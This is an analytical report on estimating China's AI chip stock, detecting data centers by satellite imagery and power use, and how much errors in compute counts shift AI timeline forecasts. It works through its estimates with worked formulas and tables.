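The delay in sending data over long distances probably doesn't prevent Chinese companies from using this compute for large training runs, because a training run needs fast connections between its chips, but not between the data center and the engineers. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible because of the delay. A reader objected to this argument on similar grounds and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

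These estimates show roughly how much of China's compute an outsider can see. Of the 3.05 million H100e, sales figures cover 1.36 million (45%). Press reports and court cases cover another 820,000 (27%), made up of King's 670,000 and the roughly 150,000 smuggled H100e that remain after discounting doubtful allegations. Analysts infer the other 860,000 (28%) without evidence of any particular chip.

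### Counting the workloads

Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk tried to check the supply estimate by estimating how many chips China needs for the AI work it does. He and Aqib Zakaria, who counted the supply, compared results only after both had finished. Corvino estimated a need of about 2.8 million H100e. He gives Zakaria's figure as 2.7 million, slightly below the total in Zakaria's own article.

Corvino starts with inference, estimating that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses need 237,000 H100e running continuously. The largest category, at 50,000, is business use through paid connections to AI models. He based that figure on what OpenAI has disclosed about its large customers, guesses about other American companies, and an assumption that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones. About 300 million casual users need only 1,000 H100e between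 them. He is least confident about the 45,000 for government surveillance, military and industrial systems.

He estimates that chips serving users are busy about 55% of the time, so work that would keep 237,000 H100e constantly busy requires 431,000 H100e.

For training, he started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and added 50% for suspected underreporting. He then scaled this up to cover five large developers, ten medium ones and five linked to the state or military, along with video and other models, and got 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year and are busy 80% of that time, each provides 2,336 hours a year, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training.

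Finally, he assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 298 million ÷ 2,336) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 20% figure is a guess based on conversations and commonly proposed figures. The result would be 5.6 million at 10%, 2.2 million at 25% and 1.9 million at 30%. Almost any plausible supply estimate falls in that range, so a near-match at 20% is weak confirmation.

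The last step also appears to count idle time twice. The first two terms already include chips that are idle between requests and training chips that are idle for eight months of the year, and Corvino gives idle training chips as one reason why the 20% is so low. If 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, it should apply only to the compute actually running. That is 237,000 H100e for inference plus a yearly average of 34,000 for training:

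271,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

This is about half of the supply estimate, with a range of 0.9 million to 2.7 million. The published result can still be right if 20% means the share of chips assigned to any work, but then four-fifths of China's AI chips would be in transit, in storage or in reserve. That is hard to believe when companies pay extra for smuggled chips. An installation delay of three months would explain only about a fifth.

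The workload count is more useful as a minimum. If Corvino's usage figures are about right, China needs at least 560,000 H100e, and nobody doubts that it has that many.

Chinese official figures provide another check, though their definitions are unclear. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites data from a Chinese industry conference showing that the country had 788 exaFLOP/s of AI compute in 16-bit arithmetic in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100e (one exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second). A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a government speech that gives 1,590 exaFLOP/s for the end of the year. That would be 1.6 million H100e if measured at 16 bits, not far below the 1.8 million in the table, but 800,000 if measured at 8 bits. The market research firm IDC had projected 1,037 exaFLOP/s for the same date, so the conference and the speech may have counted different things.

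### Rated speed and usable speed

An H100e figure for a single data center can depend on several estimates. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment at the Inner Mongolia site to estimate how much power its buildings could use. They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were in operation. By rated speed, these chips equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

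The site is one of the largest in China, but it has only about 11% of the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Together the three probably have around 250,000 H100e. That is about a seventh of the 1.8 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of the current total.

A 910C is rated at 76% of an H100. Researchers at DeepSeek found that it delivered 60% of an H100's performance at inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*. Applying the same ratio to the whole site reduces it to

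81,000 × 0.60 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 64,000 H100e.

The same discount on all of Huawei's chips would reduce China's total by about 150,000 H100e, or 5%. The loss could be larger in training, where software has to coordinate many more chips. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's, but *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) calls it "already mature and well developed". DeepSeek had released versions of its software tools for Ascend chips three weeks before that paper was written, so older tests may understate what the chips can now do.

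H100e also leaves out electricity use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. OpenAI's disclosed power and estimated chips at the end of 2025 imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e.

Rated speed understates how useful some Nvidia chips are for serving users. The H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at this task because it has more fast memory. If each H20 counted as one H100, the estimate of China's legal imports would rise from 460,000 to 1.7 million H100e. That change is more than eight times as large as the discount for Huawei's chips, so an estimate of China's usable compute needs to specify whether the compute is for training or for serving users.

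Memory also limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, but their total compute to grow by only about two-thirds, to the equivalent of 880,000 H100s. Half of the 2026 chips are the Ascend 950PR, which has about half the speed of an H100 and probably uses slower memory because China makes so little high-bandwidth memory. Another 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers supplied. In Epoch AI's model, the stockpile runs out this year.

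### The H200s in Hong Kong

The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have a third as much compute as was inside China at the end of 2025. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, attributes the chip count to two people familiar with the matter.

Beijing's reluctance to let Chinese companies depend more on American technology has limited chip imports more than American licensing has. Crawford cites House committee records showing that the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland under the new licenses. Counting approvals as imports would therefore overstate arrivals about twentyfold. Crawford also cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet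 companies got about 10,000 H200s each, which fits Grunewald's estimate if there were about four of them.

The world total already includes the Hong Kong chips if Nvidia has sold them, but not if they are still in its inventory. These chips may well include many of the 700,000 finished H200s that Nvidia held at the end of 2025. King notes that licenses are reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer, so at least eight Chinese companies would have to be waiting for the Hong Kong chips.

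For now, these chips add nothing to the compute that China can use, and including them would overstate ChinaTalk's total by about a fifth. A forecast should still list them separately until they reach the mainland, because Beijing could approve the imports at any time. Even then, the buyers would need time to install them. At around 1.1 kilowatts per chip, they would require roughly 660 megawatts of power, almost four times what Horinger uses.

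## Can hidden data centers be found by their physical traces?

Nearly all the electricity an AI chip uses turns into heat, and a large data center has to release that heat outdoors. Analysts can count the cooling equipment from above, check the result against permits and power supplies, and estimate how many chips are inside. This works well for the largest sites. An AI data center that draws less than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, looks much like many other buildings.

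### How analysts find a site

The search usually starts with a written lead. The New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The analysts then searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

Searching without a lead is much more expensive. Commercial satellite images cost from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Even at $15, one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost about $144 million, which is affordable for a government but not for a small research group.

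Unlike a warehouse, a modern AI data center has cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects it to the grid. Images in which each pixel covers 50 centimeters show most of these features, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimeters or smaller.

Permits add details that images lack. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute, and the permit documents list the number and size of the generators. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's maximum power draw, though the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than that. Local governments differ in what they publish, and the rules vary even more between countries.

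Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about how many chips a building has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that analysts can still use images to confirm what a company has built and roughly estimate its capacity. The best test of such estimates is a site whose owner later published the real numbers.

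### From 121 chillers to a chip count

Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, is such a site. On September 8, 2025, it had 121 air-cooled chillers, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Epoch AI uses a cooling unit's type, size and fans to predict how much heat it can remove, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. It estimated that these chillers could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. SemiAnalysis' *xAI’s Colossus 2* gives 119 chillers for August 22 and the same 200 MW.

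The next step needs the power used per chip. The first building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 50,000 of the same Nvidia chips and 103 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). (IT power is the power for servers and networking, without cooling.) That makes 2.06 kilowatts per chip, so Colossus 2 should have had

200,000 kW ÷ 2.06 kW ≈ 97,000 chips

97,000 × 2.53 ≈ 246,000 H100e.

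xAI's parent, SpaceX, later disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that the first cluster had about 110,000 of these chips, or 278,000 H100e. The estimate from the chillers is 12% too low. It could easily have been worse, because each step has its own error:

| Step | Value used | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chillers | 121 | Very small |
| Power they support | 200 MW | 143–280 MW for a 1.4-fold error |
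| Power per chip | 2.06 kW | About 5%, since the filing implies 2.17 kW |
| Chip type | B200 | 133,000 H100e if the chips had been H100s |
| Share of chips installed | 100% | Unknown from a count of chillers |

A chiller's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the predicted value, depending on how the owner runs it. In practice, Epoch AI's estimates have been between 77% and 118% of reference values, and it expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it tuned the model on those reference values, so its errors could be larger at new sites.

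Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can badly distort an estimate of a data center's power. When Epoch AI treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as evaporative cooling towers, its model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Even an accurate estimate of cooling capacity can lead to an overestimate of computing power. For a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's model gave seven cooling towers a total capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the IT power of each building at 79 MW, less than 40% of the cooling capacity. Spare capacity and the way manufacturers rate cooling towers probably explain the difference.

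The type of chip can matter as much as the power. If Colossus 2 had used H100s, at about 1.5 kW each, the same 200 MW would have supported only half as much compute. The 1.5 kW figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which estimated that the first Colossus needed 300 MW for 200,000 chips. Analysts usually infer the chip type from what the owner was buying a few months before the building opened, which is harder when the owner buys several types.

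In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the compute at Huawei's Wuhu data center from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e but changed its power estimate only from 199 to 197 MW (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). It had assumed that all the chips were Ascend 910Cs and now thinks that most are weaker models, including 83,600 Nvidia H20s. The new estimate gives Wuhu less compute than Huawei's Horinger site for now, although Cottier and Bye expected Wuhu to match or slightly exceed Horinger. It also brings the total for China's three largest known sites closer to 220,000 H100e than 250,000.

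It is harder to see whether the chips are installed and running. At Horinger, analysts looked for water vapor above the cooling towers, cars parked outside, and the colored "ghosts" that moving fan blades leave in satellite images. They left out a zone of nearly identical buildings because it had far fewer cooling towers. None of this shows how full the racks are, so Epoch AI multiplied its estimates by 76%, the reported occupancy rate for the whole district. That reduces the estimate for the four AI buildings from 286 MW to about 217 MW.

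Dates can be wrong too. The last two buildings at Abilene have a quarter of the site's 1.02 million H100e, but Epoch AI dated their opening to November 1 by assuming they would take as long as an earlier building did. The database can also lag behind. Oracle announced on September 10 that six of the eight buildings were ready, but Epoch AI did not raise its estimate from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e until October 28.

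### How much of the world's compute has a known location

Epoch AI's map first covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15% of the compute that chipmakers had delivered, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* dates that share to November 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten still used 15% in July 2026, although Epoch AI had put the share at 26% for the end of March. The share reached 44% in September and was 46% on December 3, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

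If chips take three months to come online, about 40 million H100e were running at the start of December. Sites that Epoch AI hasn't mapped would then hold about 22 million of them, with a range of 8 million to 28 million. Most of this unmapped compute is probably in ordinary data centers, because Epoch AI leaves out nearly all sites that opened before 2024 and has mapped few of the many sites below 100 MW. About three-quarters of the world's AI compute can be traced to a named owner through company accounts, so the owners of much of the unmapped compute are known even though its location isn't.

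Databases of computing clusters cover less because they depend more on what owners announce. Pilz and colleagues compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and estimated that these had 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. Their dataset covers the best-known systems better, including about half of those used in the 25 largest training runs, but it covers Google poorly because the company seldom publicizes where it uses its TPUs.

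Data on China is particularly weak. Pilz and colleagues needed a separate method to search for Chinese systems and list the Chinese data among their study's limitations. They suspect that owners there have become more secretive, though they found no effect on the study's coverage. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes more basic obstacles: ByteDance, the largest tenant of Chinese data centers, is private and publishes no annual report, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the sources are in Chinese. Published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

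A database with incomplete coverage can overstate China's share of the world's compute. Pilz and colleagues' database puts that share at 15%, while customs records suggest about 10%. If the true share is 10%, covering Chinese systems about 1.6 times as well as those elsewhere would produce the 15% figure. Older systems could also explain some of the difference, because the customs figure starts in 2022 and leaves them out.

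Only three of the 86 sites Epoch AI's map covered in September were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*. Even if each had as much compute as Horinger does now, together they would have only 13% of the 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China at the end of 2025.

### What is visible at each size

A site with 100,000 H100e needs on the order of 100 MW. Data centers of that size often cover tens of football fields or more, and their power equipment is easy to see in commercial images.

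A site with 10,000 H100e may cover only 2,000 square meters, but it has to release about 10 MW of heat, usually through cooling towers or large chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Smaller sites are harder to recognize, since one with 1,000 H100e uses the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 H100e has no distinctive features on the outside.

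The 10 MW limit comes partly from a small test. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program found every test site above 10 MW and missed all four below. Those four ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Four misses are also weak evidence that the program never finds small sites, since a program that finds half of them would miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or an intelligence agency's tools, might find smaller sites.

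Finding a data center among millions of buildings is also harder than recognizing one in a test. If a program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000, a search of 5 million buildings would produce 5,000 false leads.

Electricity records can help reveal a hidden data center because data centers draw power day and night with little variation. Average use is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, so a 10 MW site would draw a steady 6 to 8 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for investigators to check one by one. The number is probably much higher now, since Everlyn and colleagues track over 1,000 facilities in China alone, with an average capacity of about 24 MW.

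A steady electrical load doesn't prove that a building contains AI chips, because cryptocurrency mines can also draw steady power. American officials have identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation to see its records, while they can buy satellite images without asking anyone in the country concerned.

### More compute below the same limit

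The 10 MW limit is a limit on heat, so more compute fits below it as chips become more efficient. The table includes a planned OpenAI site, for which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects 3.6 million H100e on 1,400 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 H100e is based on the rule of thumb.

| Source of estimate | kW per H100e | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | H100e in 10 MW |
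|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, Ascend chips | 2.1 | 2.1 MW | 21 MW | 210 MW | 4,800 |
| First Colossus, H100s and H200s | 1.5 | 1.5 MW | 15 MW | 150 MW | 6,700 |
| Rule of thumb | 1.0 | 1 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW | 10,000 |
| Abilene, B200s and B300s | 0.81 | 0.8 MW | 8.1 MW | 81 MW | 12,400 |
| Shackelford, projected | 0.39 | 0.4 MW | 3.9 MW | 39 MW | 26,000 |

The Colossus figure probably includes cooling, which would make it slightly too high compared with the other sites.

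At Shackelford's projected efficiency and 40% utilization, a 10 MW site could perform nearly 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, compared with 3.4 × 10²⁵ for 10,000 H100e. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, the compute a site could run while staying below the limit would double about every 2.4 years, growing from 10,000 to 43,000 H100e in five years.

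Small sites are still falling behind the largest ones. According to Epoch AI, the compute of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. This eases the concern that a hidden site could rival the leading developers, but not the concern that one could deliver a fixed amount of training compute, which a 10 MW site can do in less time each year.

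### Tracking chips or looking for buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments should mainly track chips instead of hoping to detect secret data centers. They expect such sites to be hard to find, and the size of any one building to become less informative as distributed training, in which separate data centers work on the same model, advances. Chips are closer to the activity that a rule would regulate, and so few companies make them that officials could start keeping records at the factory.

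The Wuhu estimate supports the case for tracking chips. Epoch AI knew the site's power to within a few megawatts, judging by its own later figures, but still overestimated its compute by more than 80%. A reliable list of the chips inside would have prevented the error.

But factory records wouldn't cover the tens of millions of chips already in use. For these, Scher and Thiergart would rely on owners' declarations and on inspections, which could miss undeclared chips. Physical evidence can at least help limit estimates of how many missing chips are in one place. Using ownership records alone, Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that the largest hidden cluster could have at most about a million chips. At Abilene's efficiency, a million H100e would need about 810 MW of IT power, and only three known AI data centers have that much. Such a site would also need builders, staff and equipment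 suppliers, who would leave records or could talk about it. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, although they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000.

This kind of evidence can reveal a lot about a company that publishes little, such as ByteDance in China. ByteDance rents nearly all its data center space, and Everlyn and colleagues, who identify tenants building by building, estimate that it occupies about a fifth of the country's data center capacity. But these are commercial buildings, which are easier to trace than a secret government project, and mapping them doesn't establish which ones contain AI chips.

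Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, because checking one can expose false claims about the other. A company that claims to run B200s totaling 100,000 H100e should be able to show a building with about 80 MW of IT power. The same reasoning has already strengthened the Supermicro case, because Thailand has so little data center capacity. For 1,000 H100e, which need about 1 MW, a power check would reveal little, and investigators would have to rely mainly on chip records and people who know where the chips went.

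## How far should uncertainty about compute move AI timelines?

Forecasters who learn that the world has more AI compute than they thought should usually move their forecast dates by weeks, or by a few months if their estimate was very far off. Errors in how they define the milestone, or in how fast they expect compute to grow or software to improve, can move those dates by years.

### From a miscount to a date

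Suppose that compute grows by a factor of g every year and that the true amount exceeds the estimate by a fraction u. If the estimate reaches a certain level at time t, the true amount reached that level earlier, at the time t′ for which

(1 + u) × g^t′ = g^t

Taking logarithms gives the number of years between the two dates:

t − t′ = ln(1 + u) ÷ ln g

If the true amount of compute is double the estimate, the forecast date moves by one doubling time, or about nine months at the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for new chips.

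Counting only the chips with named owners at the end of 2025 would produce a 29% error, which moves the date by just over three months. Smugglers may have taken roughly 3% of the world's compute to China, and an error of that size moves the date by 12 days. Totals based on Nvidia's revenue avoid both errors.

Epoch AI's total leaves out some chip designers. Epoch AI puts their share of the world's AI compute at no more than 10%. If they supply the full 10%, the world has 11% more compute than Epoch AI counted, and the date moves by 42 days.

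The same error shifts a forecast by more time when compute grows slowly. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that growth then falls gradually to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. At that final rate, a 29% error would shift the forecast by almost 14 months, and a twofold error would shift it by more than three years.

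### Adding better software

Capability depends on software as well as chips, so most forecasts use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If software efficiency grows by a factor of s a year, effective compute grows by g × s, and the formula becomes

t − t′ = ln(1 + u) ÷ (ln g + ln s)

Faster software progress shrinks the shift, because the trend makes up for a missing chip sooner. METR puts software progress at 5-fold a year in January 2026. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate 3.5-fold. The table uses both rates, with physical compute growing 2.5-fold:

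| Compute is higher than believed by | Compute only | Software 3.5-fold a year | Software 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 days | 5 days | 4 days |
| 11% | 42 days | 18 days | 15 days |
| 29% | 101 days | 43 days | 37 days |
| 100% | 276 days | 117 days | 100 days |

Software progress is much harder to measure than chip sales. Whitfill and colleagues give a 95% interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. Across that range, a doubling of compute moves the forecast date by two to five months.

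Their work also allows a check based on AI abilities. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best systems doubled every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute, with the algorithms unchanged, lengthens the time horizon by about 37%. By the same relationship, 29% more compute lengthens it by 12%, an increase that takes about 36 days at the 2019–2025 rate. This is close to the figures in the table, although the two methods share some data.

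Diminishing returns to compute don't shrink the shift in timelines. Doubling compute increases the time horizon by much less than a factor of two, as the 37% figure shows, but the same weak response to compute also slows the trend against which that gain is measured. The two effects cancel if the time horizon follows a power law in compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

A more serious problem is that the table treats software progress as independent of compute. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a developer with hidden chips should also have better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues describe this with a standard equation from the economics of research. If S is software efficiency and X is the compute used for experiments, then

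dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × X^λ

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Under steady growth, S becomes proportional to X^(λ/β). A developer with 1 + u times as much compute then ends up with (1 + u)^(1 + λ/β) times as much effective compute. But the logarithm of the annual growth in effective compute is also 1 + λ/β times as large, so this factor cancels, and the shift returns to ln(1 + u) ÷ ln g.

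A 29% undercount therefore moves AI timelines by about 37 days if software progress doesn't depend on compute, and by 101 days if it depends only on compute. The 101-day figure also assumes that the developer has had the extra chips long enough to benefit from the research, and in this model that takes months. The true figure is probably in between. For example, METR's middle assumptions imply that 29% more compute raises research output by about 19%.

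### Why a steady undercount can change nothing

The formula gives the date when compute reaches a fixed level. Whether a capability forecast should also move depends on how the forecaster decided what level of compute the capability needs.

Some forecasters based the compute requirement on something other than the record of AI progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, then asked when a developer could afford it. Two later models set their requirement the same way, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. One is Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which readers can run in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The other is *GATE* (2025), an economic model in which investment pays for chips and research, and the resulting automation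 raises output. If the requirement is based on the brain, finding more chips doesn't change it, so the date moves by the full amount.

Most newer forecasts fit the requirement to past data, and a constant undercount then disappears. METR's model is a clear example. It gives the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can automate as

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln H))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, C is compute, v is the speed at which better AI turns into more automation, and H is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks. Nobody can look up H. METR in effect sets it so that f matches estimates for January 2026, when AI could automate perhaps 25% to 50% of the work. Now suppose that C was always twice as large as METR thought. H must then be twice as large too, the difference between the logarithms stays the same, and no date moves.

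An undercount that changes over time does alter the forecast, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Suppose hidden compute grew from nothing to 29% of visible compute over the past three years. Total compute grew 2.72-fold a year, but forecasters saw only 2.5-fold growth, so they overestimate how much progress a given increase in compute produces. If the hidden share now stops growing, and capability growth is proportional to compute growth, a milestone they expect in five years will arrive almost six months late. If the hidden share had instead been constant until now and then began to grow at that pace, the same milestone would arrive about five months early.

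The error in estimates of Nvidia's sales looks more like the constant case. Epoch AI's 90% interval for H100 and H200 sales ran from 15% below the median to 18% above it in early 2023, and from 15% below to 17% above in late 2024, although sales had grown twelvefold. These intervals depend heavily on assumed prices. If the assumed price is too high by the same percentage every quarter, the count is also too low by a constant percentage. Amazon's chips are a counterexample, because Epoch AI overcounted a product that had only recently entered the total. But that error was about 3.5% of the world's compute, or less than 2% a year if it built up over two years.

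### What moves the published forecasts

The compute forecast for *AI 2027* offers a useful test, because enough time has passed to compare it with the chip counts. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, split the growth of the leading developer's compute into two parts. The world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year and the developer's share of it 1.5-fold, which gives

2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4-fold a year.

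The world's stock of AI compute grew faster than Dean expected. Dean forecast 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted about 20 million. The forecast for the end of 2026 was 40 million, which the stock had probably passed by the end of September. OpenAI, Dean's example of a leading developer, was also slightly ahead of the forecast. Dean put it at 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which would have grown to about 1.6 million a year later. Epoch AI's estimate for that date is 1.74 million.

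Yet in a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project judged that AI progress was moving at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Capabilities arrived late even though compute arrived early, so better chip counts would not have corrected the forecast. One reason for the lower figure is that the group has since reduced its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of the scenario.

The AI Futures Project's current model includes the compute used to train AI systems and run research experiments, as well as the effect of AI on research itself. In most of its simulations, more than half of the progress toward human-level AI comes from software. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers. When the group rebuilt the model in December 2025, it pushed back its forecast for full coding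 automation by three to five years, mostly because it changed how it modeled the automation of research. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that three months later, one forecaster's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The group has also found a way to forecast the milestone without counting chips. It starts with the speedup that AI gives to programmers and subtracts one, so that a speedup of 2 counts as a gain of 1. One of its forecasters believes that the speedup is currently 2, that the gain doubles every five months, and that a speedup of 20 would correspond to an Automated Coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

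log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

If the milestone needs a speedup of 32, the median in the group's full model, the wait becomes 25 months. This small change in the definition affects the wait about as much as doubling the world's compute would. The present speedup affects it far more. Anthropic's employees put that speedup at 4 in an internal survey, which would give a wait of 13 months, while the forecaster's rough lower bound of 1.04 would give 44 months.

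Compute still affects this forecast indirectly, since the speedup might stop doubling every five months if developers ran short of chips. Whitfill and colleagues examined that possibility by assuming that compute limits research and then deriving how time horizons would respond to slower growth:

future time-horizon growth = future compute growth × (past time-horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

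Growth here means the growth rate in logarithms. In OpenAI's own spending forecasts, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under those forecasts, the formula moves the date for AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a forecaster would have to misjudge today's compute 39-fold to move a date by four years.

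The evidence for the formula is reasonable but thin. Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data. The line flattened a little at the top. When they allowed for this flattening, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. Their model also rules out rapid progress from AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips. Such progress would make compute less important.

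In METR's sensitivity analysis of its own model, the date of 99% automation depended mostly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. The other parameters had modest effects. But METR's note gives compute growth as a single path with no range, so the analysis doesn't fully test how much the date depends on compute growth.

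These results are for different milestones, so the table is a guide only to rough size:

| Change | Effect on the date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The world has 29% more compute than believed | 1 to 3 months | Date-shift formula |
| An Automated Coder needs a speedup of 32 instead of 20 | 3.5 months | AI Futures Project inputs |
| The present coding speedup is 1.04 instead of 4 | 31 months | AI Futures Project inputs |
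| OpenAI's compute growth slows from about 2028 | 4 to 7 years | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Each doubling of time horizon gets easier, or doesn't | Up to 21 years | METR on the AI Futures Model |

The last row shows METR's main criticism of the original AI Futures Model, which is that one poorly known parameter could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project has since added the speedup method and a method based on company revenue.

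Older forecasts show that a wrong growth rate for compute can shift the predicted date a lot. Davidson's model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data on them the model predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### A worked simulation

A small model makes it possible to compare the inputs on equal terms. If the milestone needs M times as much effective compute as the best AI has today, the wait in years is

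T = (ln M − ln(1 + u)) ÷ (ln g + ln s)

The range for M comes from METR's assumptions. At METR's middle value for the speed of automation, going from 37.5% automation of AI research (the middle of its range for January 2026) to 99% takes about 2 million times as much effective compute. The 90% interval runs from about 20,000 to 200 million. Software progress is 5-fold a year, with a range from 2.5 to 10, and compute growth is 2.6-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 3.4. The true amount of compute today may differ from the estimate by up to a factor of 1.6 in either direction, which is as wide as Epoch AI's interval for Google DeepMind.

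Each input takes its low, middle or high value, with probabilities of 18.5%, 63% and 18.5%. These weights are a standard substitute for random draws and allow an exact calculation over all 81 combinations. The average wait is 5.8 years, with a standard deviation of 1.6 years. An input's share of the variance is the fraction that would disappear, on average, if forecasters knew that input exactly.

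| Input | Low to high | Wait at low value | Wait at high value | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute needed | 20,000 to 200 million times | 3.9 years | 7.5 years | 49% |
| Software progress | 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year | 7.8 years | 4.5 years | 42% |
| Compute growth | 2-fold to 3.4-fold a year | 6.3 years | 5.1 years | 6% |
| Today's compute | 0.63 to 1.6 times the estimate | 5.8 years | 5.5 years | 0.5% |

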